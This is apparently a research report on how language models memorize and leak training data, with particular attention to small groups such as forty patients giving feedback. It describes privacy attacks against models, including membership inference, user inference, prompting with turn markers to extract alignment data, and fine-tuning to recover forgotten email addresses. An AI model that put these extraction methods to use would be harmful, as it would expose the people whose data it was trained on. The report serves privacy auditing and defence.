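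Training a separate control for every example would have required thousands of models, so the team used one control trained on none of the 6,554 programs. This can make the memorization rates too high. If a model learns a phrase from fifty synthetic programs, leaving out one of them changes nothing, but the test still counts the phrase as memorized. The equivalent for the forty patients would be to compare the assistant with one trained without any of their chats. That would measure what the model learned from the group, which matters for group disclosure, but it wouldn't show whose chat the information came from.

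### Memorization rates by stage

| How the examples entered training | Model | Ordinary lines memorized | Invented paths repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Gemini Nano-1 | 17.6% | 50% |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | Gemini Nano-1 | 0.9% | 0% |
| Direct preference learning | Gemma 2B | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Direct preference learning | Gemma 7B | 19.5% | 0.6% |

Models memorized ordinary lines about a twentieth as often when trained through a reward model as when fine-tuned, but direct preference learning gave no such protection.

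The gap would probably be smaller in a commercial product. The fine-tuned model went through the examples 18 times, with much larger adjustments at each step than the control had, and it ended up worse at its job, scoring 51 per cent on a standard test of filling in single lines, against 71 per cent for the control. A developer who checked quality would have stopped earlier. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tracked how much several small models memorized sensitive details during fine-tuning. Memorization kept rising until training had run about ten times as long as the models took to reach their best predictions on unseen text. Stopping when those predictions were best removed much of the memorization, though least for rare details.

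Pappu and colleagues tested direct preference learning on Gemma models instead of Gemini Nano-1, so the comparison changes both the learning method and the model. Because their controls were Gemma models without this training, some of the matches may come from the models getting better at completing code in general.

The 0.6 per cent rate for invented paths doesn't rule out a model that has memorized every path, because the test counts a path only when it appears in the right program. The researchers assigned the 100 paths to programs at random, so a model that had memorized all of them, but not which belonged where, would be right about 1 per cent of the time if it always wrote one. The path to the folder of medical records would disclose the name of the man on it even if it appeared in the wrong program.

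Memorization from one stage can also survive the next. The team fine-tuned a model on the synthetic programs, then applied reinforcement learning with a reward model that had never seen them. The model retained between 43 and 47 per cent of the 319 ordinary lines it had memorized in fine-tuning. The invented paths appeared in 54.8 per cent of completions before reinforcement learning and in between 12.6 and 54.8 per cent afterwards, depending on the strength of a penalty that developers use to keep the model close to its starting point. The strongest penalty did not reduce the leakage at all. The pilot's correction could enter training at both stages, and a reward model does little to protect her if her words are already in the model when reinforcement learning begins.

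Reinforcement learning also reuses people's questions as prompts. After 70 passes through the data, the model could reproduce the rest of a prompt from its opening words for fewer than 0.5 per cent of the prompts. The rate stayed below 1 per cent on three datasets in Gemini Pro, a much larger model. The team also found little memorization of the reward model's data in Gemini Pro, including in a test on ordinary conversations.

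All of these rates depend on near-exact matching, which can miss a lot. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) prompted openly available models with only the marker that opens a user's turn. The models then wrote the user's message themselves, often one very close to an example from their fine-tuning or reinforcement learning data. One model reproduced a maths question and its explanation but changed four of the five answer options. The strings were only 70 per cent alike, so a 90 per cent cut-off would have missed the match. The team estimated that string matching finds at most a tenth of what matching by meaning finds.

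Multiplying Pappu's 0.9 per cent by ten would still be wrong, because Barbero and colleagues studied other models and counted resemblances that a model without the same training might also produce. But a paraphrase can expose a patient as easily as a quotation can. Chat companies normally control the markers this attack relies on, so their customers can't use it.

### Why a reward model leaks less

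In reinforcement learning, the chat model receives only a score, not the preferred text. Suppose the consultant's advice is 15 tokens long and the chat model would choose each token with a probability of one in ten. It would then write the whole sentence about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. Even the highest possible score from the reward model has no effect until the chat model writes that sentence. Fine-tuning on the sentence raises the probability of its tokens directly, whether or not the model would ever have written them.

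A reward model could in principle gradually lead the chat model to the sentence by giving higher scores to answers that came closer to it. Pappu and colleagues tried to provoke this by training a reward model only on the programs with file paths, so that it learned to favour only personal-looking paths, and by weakening the penalty for drifting from the starting point. They still found no memorized paths.

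When the researchers weakened the penalty with the full set of examples, the model eventually wrote only "#", the sign that opens a comment in Python. The reward model had probably learned to score comments highly, because comments made up 40 to 50 per cent of the lines in the ordinary programs and the researchers had labelled all of those lines as preferred.

The reward model therefore worked somewhat like aggregation in a table, passing on a tendency of the whole dataset but losing the individual lines. That would protect the pilot's sentence but not a preference that the whole group shares. If all forty patients preferred answers that mention antidepressants, reinforcement learning could teach the assistant to bring up antidepressants whenever someone names the disease.

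The reward model itself also retains information about its training data. Reward models trained on the programs with file paths scored the preferred programs clearly higher than the others, while a reward model that had never seen these programs scored both kinds almost alike. Anyone who could query a reward model might use such differences to test whether a text was in its training data. To protect against this, the developer must keep the reward model private or add noise when training it.

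Direct preference learning has no such bottleneck. In its best-known form, direct preference optimization (DPO), the chat model's own probabilities serve as the score. If P₀ is the probability that the model gave an answer before this stage and P the probability it gives now, the score is

r = β × ln(P / P₀)

where β is a setting that the developer chooses. Training puts these scores into the Bradley–Terry formula, under which a three-point lead corresponds to a 95 per cent preference. At β = 0.1, a common choice, a three-point lead requires the ratio between the preferred and rejected answers' probabilities to change by a factor of e³⁰, or about ten trillion. Training doesn't have to go that far, but any progress has to come from making the preferred wording more probable or the rejected wording less so. Pappu and colleagues used a variant called identity preference optimization, which also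 works on the probabilities of the collected answers.

### Detecting whose preferences a model trained on

A model that never repeats a patient's words may still reveal that they were in its training data. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, built a membership test for preference data called PREMIA. It assumes that the attacker has a question with its two answers, can read the probabilities that the model assigns to them, and has a reference model, ideally the version from before preference training. The test score is

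Δ = P(preferred) / P₀(preferred) − P(rejected) / P₀(rejected)

A high value suggests that the model trained on this pair. The team measured success by AUROC, the chance that a random pair from the training data scores higher than a random pair from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

The experiments used two datasets. One contained answers from the question site Stack Exchange, where readers' votes decided which answer counted as preferred. The other contained film reviews, where the more positive text was preferred.

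| Model | Data | Direct preference learning | With a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Stack Exchange | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2 (smallest) | Stack Exchange | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Mistral-7B | Film reviews | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| GPT-2 (smallest) | Film reviews | 0.77 | 0.55 |

On Stack Exchange, direct preference learning exposed the pairs almost completely, while tests on models trained with a reward model did little better than guessing. The attack still scored between 0.86 and 0.88 when a model of another size from the same family replaced the exact earlier version. For Mistral-7B, the score for rejected answers alone was 0.76, so both the text the pilot preferred and the vague reply she marked down could be detectable.

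The larger models leaked very little on film reviews. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the ease of the task, because Mistral-7B could tell the preferred review from the rejected one more than 90 per cent of the time after a fifth of one pass through the data. Learning a general rule reduces the need to fit individual pairs. Questions about a rare disease are probably more like Stack Exchange questions, since no simple rule determines the right answer.

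Training with a reward model, the safer method, did not reduce answer quality in this experiment. Mistral-7B's answers to Stack Exchange questions scored −0.77 on average after this training and −1.04 after direct preference learning (higher is better). Developers choose the direct method mainly because it is simpler and takes less computing.

Feng and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the difference. With a reward model, the chat model can train on as many of its own answers as the developer likes, while the direct method learns only from the answers that people rated. In their proof, the upper limit on the direct method's error is lower than the other method's on the rated questions and higher on new ones, which is the pattern of a model that has fitted its training data too closely. But the real errors may be well below these limits, so the experiments are better evidence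 than the proof.

### What a successful test would tell an insurer

A membership test with an AUROC of 0.93 can still flag more non-members than members, because membership is rare among the people an insurer would check. Suppose 1,000 applicants have each handed over an old exchange about their health, and 40 of them gave feedback to the patients' assistant. If the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width, the test can catch 79 per cent of members while wrongly flagging 10 per cent of the others, or about 32 members and 96 non-members. A flag then raises the chance that an applicant is a patient from 4 per cent to 25 per cent, which does not prove membership but could easily influence a decision.

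*Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (Yang, Liu and Li, 2026) applied an adapted version of PREMIA to a model with much less training, Gemma 2 2B after 100 steps of direct preference learning on a pool of 1,000 pairs. The method distinguished training pairs from unused ones with an AUROC of 0.80. Each run tested only 83 to 100 training pairs and as many unused ones, and the result varied noticeably over three runs. Still, a group of forty patients could easily produce a hundred comparisons.

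Yang and colleagues then added invented pairs in which the preferred answer withheld a private identifier and the rejected answer revealed it. The attack's AUROC fell to about 0.6. The improvement varied by type of data and doesn't guarantee protection against other attacks.

LiRA, a stronger membership test, compares many models. *Have it your way* (2023) describes its three steps. The attacker first trains imitation models on different parts of the data, so that some are trained on each example and others aren't. For each example, the attacker then fits one bell curve to the scores from models trained on it and another to the scores from models that weren't. Finally, the attacker calculates how much more likely the real model's score is under the first curve than under the second. If the pilot's exchange averages 6 in models trained on it and 2 in the others, both with a standard deviation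 of 1, a score of 5 is e⁴, or about 55, times as likely if the real model trained on her exchange.

*Auditing Preference-Based Post-Training of LLMs via Strong Membership Inference Attacks*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, adapted this method to preference data under the name LiRA-J. The audit found privacy risks across a range of datasets and model families, and patterns of vulnerability differed among the common training methods. It also examined regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its data too closely.

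Regularization matters because LiRA does best against models that have overfitted. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA loses much of its advantage against models trained with ordinary safeguards, and that a flagged record is much less likely to be a member when members are rare. The list of most vulnerable records also changed from run to run, although LiRA's overall ranking of records was still somewhat informative. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks* (2025) found similar instability in models trained on general text, where many decisions about single examples were no better than a coin flip. A developer who wants to know whether the pilot is exposed should therefore repeat the test on several training runs.

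### Text that training doesn't score

Much of what a user types may never be a direct target of training. When developers fine-tune a chat model they often score only the answer. If x is the user's message and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the answer, training minimizes

L = −Σ log P(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1})

The sum covers only the answer. The model reads the user's message to predict the answer, but training doesn't reward it for predicting the message.

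Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, a team at OpenAI, tested how this affects memorization. They planted examples with random codes among ordinary training data, such as customers' questions to a bank. Every code stood in the scored answer. In some runs it also stood in the customer's message, and in others the researchers had blanked it out there. Afterwards they gave the model the message without the code and ranked the right code among all 10,000 four-digit possibilities by the probability the model gave it. They report the result as exposure, which is

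log₂(10,000) − log₂(rank)

A code that ranks first has the maximum exposure of 13.3, and one that ranks in the middle has an exposure of 1. When the training message contained the code, the median exposure in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, stayed below 1.2 even after the model had trained on each example 64 times. When the message didn't contain the code, the median reached the maximum by 16 repetitions. In the first case the model had only learned to copy the code from the message. When the researchers put a different code there, the model wrote the new one every time.

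When the message contained the code in an encoded form, such as binary, the results were in between. The harder it was to work out the answer from the message, the more the model memorized. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found the same pattern with invented job applications, where the model had to produce a number calculated from details in each application. The model memorized almost nothing when the rule was easy to learn, but when the rule was too hard, it linked each number to the applicant's name.

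This makes corrections risky to train on. If a reviewer turns the pilot's correction into a good answer, the scored text contains her consultant's advice, which can't be inferred from her question. The planted codes leaked most under these conditions. A reply that only repeats a detail from her own message would carry less risk.

Since every code was in an answer, the OpenAI experiments don't show what happens to details that appear only in the user's message. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested that case with real hospital records. They fine-tuned models on 26,306 German discharge summaries to write follow-up plans, so patients' names appeared in the input but not in the scored text. Such text can still influence what the model learns, because training adjusts how the model uses it to predict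 the answer.

The researchers tested whether the model would complete names when given the 50 tokens before each name and its first letter. In one run, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model completed 25 names correctly before fine-tuning and 91 after it. But the number of different names was 15 both times, and the average over several runs was 46 correct completions. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model went from 83 correct completions to 48. Some of the base models' correct completions must be guesses at common names, so these figures show a modest and inconsistent effect. Little of it would count as memorization of a particular patient by the counterfactual standard.

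### Experiments that count examples instead of people

The models in most of these experiments are far smaller than those behind popular chat services, and nearly all the secrets are artificial. The results for Gemini Pro suggest that size alone doesn't remove the protection a reward model provides. The effect of using artificial secrets is harder to assess, because a four-digit code has only one correct form, while a family's medical history can be disclosed in many different wordings.

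None of the experiments varied how many people supplied the feedback. The closest equivalent to contributors in Pappu and colleagues' data is the invented paths, and their number was fixed at 100. Szep and colleagues used data from real patients, but the records were not grouped by patient. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026), which adds noise to direct preference learning, protects individual records and leaves protecting all of a user's records together to future work.

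Feng and colleagues do derive a formula that contains the number of training examples, n, and conclude from it that smaller datasets are at greater risk. Their lower limit on the strength of the best attack includes the term

ln(1 − (1 − 1/(nα))ⁿ)

where α depends on how closely the model has fitted its data. At α = 0.5, the term is −0.138 for 40 examples and −0.145 for a million. The difference is too small to matter, so the formula gives almost no reason to think that a small group is in more danger than a large one. Any such reason has to come from measurements.

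A direct experiment would train one model on 600 rated chats from 600 people and another on 600 chats from forty, then compare how much each reveals about a contributor. It would need to control the other training data as carefully as the number of people. In the OpenAI experiments with GPT-OSS-20B, codes that appeared four times in training had a median exposure of 3.4 when every planted code appeared four times. Their median reached the maximum of 13.3 when the researchers mixed in codes that appeared more often, even though the text of the four-time examples was the same. If preference data behaves similarly, a developer could test the pilot's chat, find it safe, and then expose it by adding feedback from other patients.

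## Audits of who is memorized, by person and by group

A few people can be badly exposed even when the average memorization rate is low, as the dispute over anonymous models showed. Those people are unlikely to be a random selection. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), Vitaly Feldman proved that when data contains many rare kinds of example, a model must memorize some that appear only once to be as accurate as possible.

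### Why accurate models memorize rare examples

Feldman's theorem covers a simple kind of learning. Each training example is a question with one right answer, the questions fall into many types, and nobody knows beforehand how common any type is. His measure of memorization compares training with and without an example:

memorization = P(right answer after training with it) − P(right answer after training without it)

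Suppose the assistant repeats the advice of the ferry pilot's consultant 90 per cent of the time after training on her chat, and would have given the same advice 20 per cent of the time without it. The score is 0.7. In its simplest form, the theorem is

error ≥ best possible error + τ₁ × M

The left side is the expected share of new questions that the model gets wrong. The best possible error is the lowest that any training method could reach with the same data. M is the expected number of examples that appear only once in the training data and that the model still gets wrong after training. τ₁ is the cost of each such miss. It equals the average frequency of a question type, given that the type appeared exactly once among n training examples:

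τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is the frequency of a type and E is the average over all types. The chance that a type appears exactly once is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so the fraction is an average of the frequencies, weighted toward types that tend to appear once.

A small case shows where the cost comes from. An assistant trains on 1,000 questions. Half of everything its users ask belongs to 500 uncommon types, each of which accounts for one question in a thousand. The other half belongs to 500,000 freak types, each of which accounts for one in a million. On average, about 184 uncommon types and 500 freak types will appear exactly once in the training data, so

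τ₁ ≈ (184 × 0.001 + 500 × 0.000001) / 684 ≈ 0.00027

A model that gets all 684 of these questions wrong has an error rate at least 684 × 0.00027, or 18 percentage points, above the best possible. Nearly all of that loss comes from the 184 uncommon types. These and the 500 freak types each appear once in the training data, so the training process can't distinguish them. To avoid the loss, the model has to memorize all 684 answers, including 500 that will almost never help anyone. If the pilot's question appears once, there is a 73 per cent chance that it is one of the 500.

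Feldman also calculated what happens when a developer limits memorization, which is one effect of adding noise in training. He imagined a large group that supplies 50,000 examples and a small one that supplies 10,000, each with 5,000 types of question and ten possible answers. Capping every example's memorization score at 0.5 adds about 1.5 percentage points to the large group's error rate and 3.5 points to the small group's. Even without the cap, the best method gets 11.3 per cent of the small group's questions wrong, against 1.8 per cent for the large group.

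The theorem applies only where the model can't work out an answer from other examples, and the penalty for not memorizing nearly vanishes if no type has a frequency close to 1/n. It also covers only answers, not the wording of whole records, although in a chat the answer is text that somebody wrote. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first test of the theory on language tasks. A later survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), cites studies of both images and text as support but describes it as unclear how far the theory extends to more typical datasets.

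The theorem means that a developer who suppresses memorization will lose accuracy mainly on questions like those of the forty patients. More feedback from the same group would reduce this loss. If five patients pass on the same advice, the model can learn it without depending on any one of them.

### Patients whom an attacker can almost always detect

Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, measured privacy risk for each patient. They trained 200 models on each of seven medical datasets, including chest X-rays, mammograms, heart traces and emergency department records. Each model trained on a random half of the patients, so about half the models had trained on any given record. The models make diagnoses rather than write text. They tend to be slightly more confident about records they trained on, so an attacker can use their confidence to test whether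 a record was in the training data.

For each record, the researchers compared the confidence of the two sets of models. If μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation for models that trained on the record, and μ₀ and σ₀ are those for models that didn't, the success of the attack is

AUROC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. In the earlier example of the LiRA attack, the pilot's exchange averaged 6 in models trained on it and 2 in the others, with a standard deviation of 1. That gives Φ(2.83), or 0.998. The researchers then gave each patient the score of their most exposed record, because detecting one record is enough to show that the patient took part.

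When the team pooled all the records, as most audits do, the attacks did little better than guessing. But every dataset contained a few highly exposed patients, some of whom the attack detected almost perfectly. Using each patient's highest score can make people with many records look exposed by chance, but this effect is too small to explain the result. The mammogram dataset has about 19 images per woman, and with 100 models on each side, chance would raise the highest of 19 scores from 0.5 to only about 0.58.

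Larger models exposed more people. In a collection of skin images, the share of patients with a score of at least 0.95 rose with model size, from zero to 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. The largest model also diagnosed much better. This collection doesn't identify patients, so the team counted each image as one patient. Knolle and colleagues cite theoretical work of the kind Feldman began and conclude that a trade-off between privacy and accuracy is inevitable, particularly for rare diseases. But in their own chest X-ray results, the larger models were more exposed without being more accurate. Evidently, a developer can avoid some memorization without losing accuracy.

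The team also looked at the most exposed 1 per cent of records and compared them with the whole dataset.

| Dataset | Group | Share among the most exposed 1% of records, relative to the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | Patients on Medicaid (US public insurance for people with low incomes) | +126% |
| Emergency department | Black patients | +31% |
| Emergency department | Patients with cancer | +18% |
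| Mammograms | Findings suspicious of cancer | +1,179% |
| Mammograms | Extremely dense breasts | +755% |
| Mammograms | Almost entirely fatty breasts | +90% |
| Mammograms | Benign tumour findings | +60% |

The mammogram models learned to predict breast density without being given the tumour findings. Yet images with suspicious findings were almost 13 times as common among the most exposed records as in the whole dataset. A developer therefore can't identify the exposed groups from what a model is meant to learn. Most of the heavily over-represented groups supplied less than 20 per cent of their dataset's records, but the correlation between group size and exposure was only weak to moderate. Small groups are at higher risk on average, but people in large groups can also be exposed.

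Some emergency patients remained easy to detect even when the attacker lacked their full record and knew only basic facts such as their age, sex, main complaints and vital signs. A nurse or a relative might well know these facts.

These figures come from diagnostic models, so they can't be used as estimates for a chatbot. The method would also work on a large language model, but training 200 versions of one would cost far more than most developers would pay for an audit.

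Averages can mislead in the same way when a developer tries to remove someone's data after training. Unlearning means adjusting a trained model so that it behaves as though it had never trained on certain records. *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) argues that unlearning leaves minorities at more risk than people assume. An audit could miss the problem by testing too few of their records. If the patients supplied 600 of a million chats, and the developer tested its unlearning method on 1,000 chosen at random, on average fewer than one of those would come from a patient.

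### Recognizing a person from other things they wrote

The membership tests described so far need the record itself, or part of it. An attacker who knows somebody is more likely to have other things that person wrote. Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, showed that this can be enough. Their attack takes a few texts by the same person, none of which needs to be in the training data, and calculates

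score = average of ln(P(text) / P₀(text))

P is the probability the fine-tuned model gives to a text, and P₀ is the probability under a reference model, normally the same model before fine-tuning. A high score suggests that the model has learned how this person writes or what they write about. If the pilot's brother has a few of her emails, he could use them to test whether she gave feedback to the patients' assistant, even if he has never seen her chats.

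Researchers fine-tuned a small model, GPT-Neo with 125 million parameters, on three collections of text and tried to distinguish people in the training data from people outside it.

| Text | People | Median texts per person | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on Reddit | 5,194 | 144 | 0.56 |
| News articles (each website counts as a person) | 2,839 | 87 | 0.66 |
| Emails from the energy company Enron | 136 | 279 | 0.88 |

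The attack worked best on the smallest population, the Enron staff. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of population size, because the Enron staff also wrote more texts each, and emails contain names and signatures that make their authors easier to recognize. A single email was enough to raise the AUROC for Enron to 0.73.

Kandpal and colleagues isolated the effect of the amount of text per person. They created artificial users by inserting a short phrase into everything that real users had written. On the news articles, the AUROC for these users was 0.77 when each supplied 100 texts and close to 0.5 when each supplied five. Inserting a phrase of only five tokens also raised the AUROC from 0.63 to 0.69, so an email signature or a favourite expression can make someone easier to detect.

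Their mathematical analysis points to the same two factors, the share of the training data that a person supplies and how much that person's text differs from everybody else's. Suppose half of the pilot's chats mention a ferry, compared with one in a thousand of other people's. If she supplies a fortieth of the training data, the share of chats that mention a ferry is

(1/40) × 0.5 + (39/40) × 0.001 ≈ 0.0135

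A model that fits this data perfectly would mention ferries about 13 times as often as a model trained without her. If she were one of 5,000 equal contributors, it would mention them only 1.1 times as often, which is hard to detect. The larger group protects her because other people also write about ferries. If nobody else did, any mention would point to her, no matter how large the group was.

Limiting each person's contribution therefore works well for a service with many users but badly for a small group. In the earlier example, where the pilot wrote 540 of the patients' 600 chats, a limit of five chats each would leave 50. The pilot's share of the chats would fall from 90 to 10 per cent, but the share of a patient who wrote a single chat would rise from 0.17 to 2 per cent.

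Other common precautions gave little protection. On the news articles, the attack reached 95 per cent of its final success in the first 5 per cent of training, so stopping early enough to prevent it would have lost much of the improvement from fine-tuning. Removing duplicate texts by the same author lowered the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.59. A model ten times as large was no more vulnerable, unlike in the medical audit, although both models were very small by current standards.

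This kind of learning can also harm a person when nobody attacks the model. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026), which builds on the work of Knolle and colleagues, finds that training on a patient's past records shifts the model's predictions for that patient's later, unseen records. The shift appeared even when the patient's health had changed, so in some cases the model apparently relied on features of the person instead of signs of the disease. According to the study, people who contribute data could later receive wrong diagnoses. If a chat model behaved similarly, the pilot might ask about a new drug in two years and get advice suited to her old condition.

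### Dataset size, training length and a minority in the mixture

A developer can't easily change who the patients are, but can choose how to train on their feedback. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, whose findings on early stopping came up earlier, varied these choices one at a time. To separate memorization from ordinary learning, they split the training data in half at random and trained one model on each half. For each token, they then calculated

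advantage = ln P(token) − ln P_ref(token)

where P comes from the model that trained on the text and P_ref from the model that trained on the other half. Anything both halves teach cancels out. If the first model gives the pilot's word "Tuesday" a probability of 40 per cent and the second gives it 2 per cent, the advantage is ln 20, or 3.0, and it comes from something specific to the first half.

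Models memorized more of each example when they trained on fewer examples, on every dataset and over a more than tenfold range of training set sizes. They also memorized more at higher learning rates (larger adjustments at each training step), even among models that fitted their training data equally well. Larger models didn't consistently memorize more, as long as training stopped when predictions on unseen text were best.

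Adding other people's data may not protect a small group from memorization. In one experiment, the training set contained 2,000 invented job applications, each with a question. Most of the questions could be answered from the application. A small share asked for the applicant's favourite number, which the application didn't include, so the model could learn the answer only by memorizing it. When these examples made up 1 per cent of the data, or 20 applications, the model memorized them far more strongly than when it trained on the same 20 alone. At 5 to 10 per cent, adding the other applications made no difference.

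The cause was the rule for when to stop training. When the model trained on the 20 applications alone, its predictions on unseen text stopped improving after one pass, because the applications contained nothing to generalize from. In the mixture, the majority's examples kept improving those predictions for several more passes, and the model saw the 20 numbers again on each pass. A developer who adds the forty patients' chats to a million others, and stops training when the average user gets the best answers, might expose the patients in the same way.

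The team's remedy, a training penalty called TRAP, applies to the model trained on one half of the data whenever its advantage over the other model on any token exceeds a set threshold. The developer doesn't have to label which words are private. In a mixture where an ordinary model had memorized the 20 secret numbers almost perfectly, the penalty reduced memorization to close to the level of an untrained model and made predictions only slightly worse. Standard methods for preventing overfitting hardly helped.

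TRAP has two weaknesses for small groups, because a fact that appears in both halves of the data cancels out. If most of the patients mention antidepressants, the penalty does nothing to stop the model from learning that. And if the pilot's chats fall into both halves, her own details cancel out too, so the developer has to divide the data by person. The method also gives no mathematical guarantee. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues didn't test it against an attacker who trains imitation models, and the finished model learns directly from only half of the data.

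### Small language communities

Language itself could affect exposure. Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (2025), in *The Model's Language Matters*, fine-tuned small models on 10,000 sentences of medical text in English, French, Spanish or Italian. They gave each model the first few words of training sentences and counted how many different passages it reproduced. When given five words, the English model reproduced fewer than 1,000 passages, the French about 1,200, the Spanish more than 6,000 and the Italian more than 8,000.

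Membership tests gave a different ranking of the languages. The attack was right 59 per cent of the time in English, 51 to 54 per cent in Spanish and Italian, and 50 per cent in French, which is no better than guessing. Mishra and colleagues attribute the differences to the languages' structure, such as how repetitive they are and how many forms their words take. But they used a different pretrained model for each language, and different types of model for the two attacks, so the models may account for much of the difference. All four languages also have tens of millions of speakers.

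For a language with a few thousand speakers, the other experiments are a better guide. There is less text to train on, and each contributor supplies a larger share of it. A base model that is weak in the language also has more to learn from each chat. If it still predicts grammar and common phrases poorly, it may store whole sentences, as the models in the job-application experiments did when a rule was too difficult to learn.

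A language with few users also makes the training data easier to search. An attacker who writes a prompt in that language steers the model towards the few texts written in it, whereas a prompt in English draws on the writing of millions of people. If only forty people have used the assistant in that language, anything personal in the reply probably came from one of them or from the small amount of published text. Developers could get much better evidence than this reasoning by running a user inference test separately for each language.

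### Comparing a model before and after an update

Anyone who can question a model before and after an update can look for what the update added, much as a reader can subtract one published total from another. For a given text, the attacker calculates

change = ln P_new(text) − ln P_old(text)

The old version acts as the control, so advice that is also in medical textbooks should produce only a small change.

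Suppose the developer adds the forty patients' feedback in one update that contains nothing else about their disease. When asked what patients who work at sea should do about the drug, the old version gives the consultant's advice once in 10,000 attempts and the new version once in 50. An attacker can detect this difference without seeing any probabilities. In 200 attempts with each version, the new one should give the advice about four times and the old one almost certainly never.

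Two versions of a table can be subtracted exactly, but two versions of a model are harder to compare. An update changes all of the model's answers a little, and unrelated changes obscure the effect of the new data, particularly when the developer alters several things at once. The main protection is therefore the number of people whose data arrives in the same update. The total number in the training data matters less, because everyone else's data is already in the old version and so doesn't account for the difference between the two.

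The user inference attack and the membership test that Feng and colleagues ran on preference data both show that such comparisons can work. Each compared a general model with one fine-tuned on a single collection, and the user inference attack used the same model before fine-tuning as its reference. A routine update of a chat service mixes data from many more people, so it would probably reveal less about each of them. An update for one firm's programmers, or for speakers of one language, would be much more like these experiments.

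Before releasing a new version of a model, a developer could compare its answers to questions about small groups with the previous version's, as a statistical agency checks each new table against the old ones. The developer could also hold back a small group's feedback until a release can include it with feedback from many others. Withdrawing the old version helps against people who start looking later, but not against anyone who saved its answers or downloaded the model.

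Further training doesn't reliably remove what an earlier version learned. *Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained models on pairs of names and email addresses from Enron and then on unrelated text until the models gave fewer of the addresses correctly. An attacker with a copy of the later model had it guess addresses, then fine-tuned it on the guesses to which it gave the highest probabilities. Across six models, this increased the share of addresses the attacker could recover by 6 to 21 percentage points.

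In the clearest test, recovery of email addresses rose from 42 to 63 per cent in a model that had once trained on them and didn't rise in a matching model that never had. The attack was much weaker when the link between name and answer was random. Company email addresses tend to follow a pattern, so the result is more worrying for contact details than for the pilot's medical history. Li and colleagues assumed that the attacker can fine-tune the model, which is always possible with a downloaded model but often not with a chat service.

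### How far to trust membership tests

Membership audits all depend on attacks that may be less reliable than they look. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* tested the LiRA attack with 256 imitation models on three image datasets and one dataset of shopping records. Earlier evaluations had often attacked overfitted models and set the threshold for a positive result using the target model's own training data, which a real attacker wouldn't have. Without these advantages, the attack's positive results were often much less reliable.

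Starting from a pretrained model weakened the attack further, which matters for chat services because they always fine-tune one. The study also cites a comparison of six attacks in which less than 40 per cent of the records flagged in either of two runs were flagged in both. For two lists of 100 records, that means at most 57 in common.

These results weaken claims about average exposure more than claims about the most exposed people. Knolle and colleagues also took steps to prevent overfitting and found that attacks were weak on average. Their score for each patient already accounts for variation between training runs, because σ₁ and σ₀ measure how much the confidence on a record varies from model to model. A patient can score 0.95 only if training on the record changes that confidence by a large amount compared with this variation. Such patients are exposed in nearly every run. The unstable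 results probably come from the many records near the threshold.

A developer could combine the two approaches by training a few dozen small versions of a model, scoring every contributor in each one, and treating only those with high average scores as exposed. The results would be only a rough guide to the full-size model, but they would show which contributors to test in it.

How much a positive result proves also depends on who carries out the test. The test in the earlier example caught 79 per cent of members and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the others, but a positive result left the insurer only 25 per cent sure because few of the applicants were patients. Suppose a nurse at a clinic knows 50 people with the disease, 20 of whom gave feedback. The same test would flag about 16 of the 20 and 3 of the other 30, so about 84 per cent of its positive results would be right. A test's errors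 therefore protect people less when the attacker has fewer people to choose from.

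## Minimum group sizes in the analysis of AI conversations

Developers also study conversations to learn what people use their chat services for, and they publish some of the results as topics with counts. Staff can check these before publication, like the cells of a census table. Anthropic built a system that relies on minimum counts, and Google researchers built one that adds noise, so the two methods can be compared on one task.

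### How Clio works

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe Clio, Anthropic's system for analyzing AI conversations. Clio starts with a random sample of conversations, one million in the main study. For each conversation, a small model answers set questions, such as what the user wanted and which language they used. It is instructed to leave out all proper nouns, including names and places. For the ferry pilot's chat, the answer might be "The user asked whether to stop a medicine before a pregnancy".

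Software then converts each answer into 768 numbers that represent its meaning, and the k-means algorithm sorts the answers into k clusters. It places k centres among the answers, assigns each answer to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its answers, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters barely change. Clio discards any cluster with too few accounts or too few conversations, so one very active person, such as the pilot with her 540 chats, can't meet both minimums alone. For each remaining cluster, a larger model reads 50 of its answers and 50 similar ones from outside it, then writes a title and a two-sentence description, again without private details. Finally, an auditor model removes any cluster whose description it rates as private.

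Clustering would probably protect the forty patients before the minimum group size had any effect. Many people without their disease ask about medicines and pregnancy, so Clio would group the pilot's question with theirs, much as the Census Bureau might merge a small tribe into a larger category. A question that only these patients ask, perhaps about a drug nobody else takes, might form its own cluster, which Clio would drop if it was too small. Either way, Anthropic would learn little about what the patients need. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that their privacy measures may hide some important clusters.

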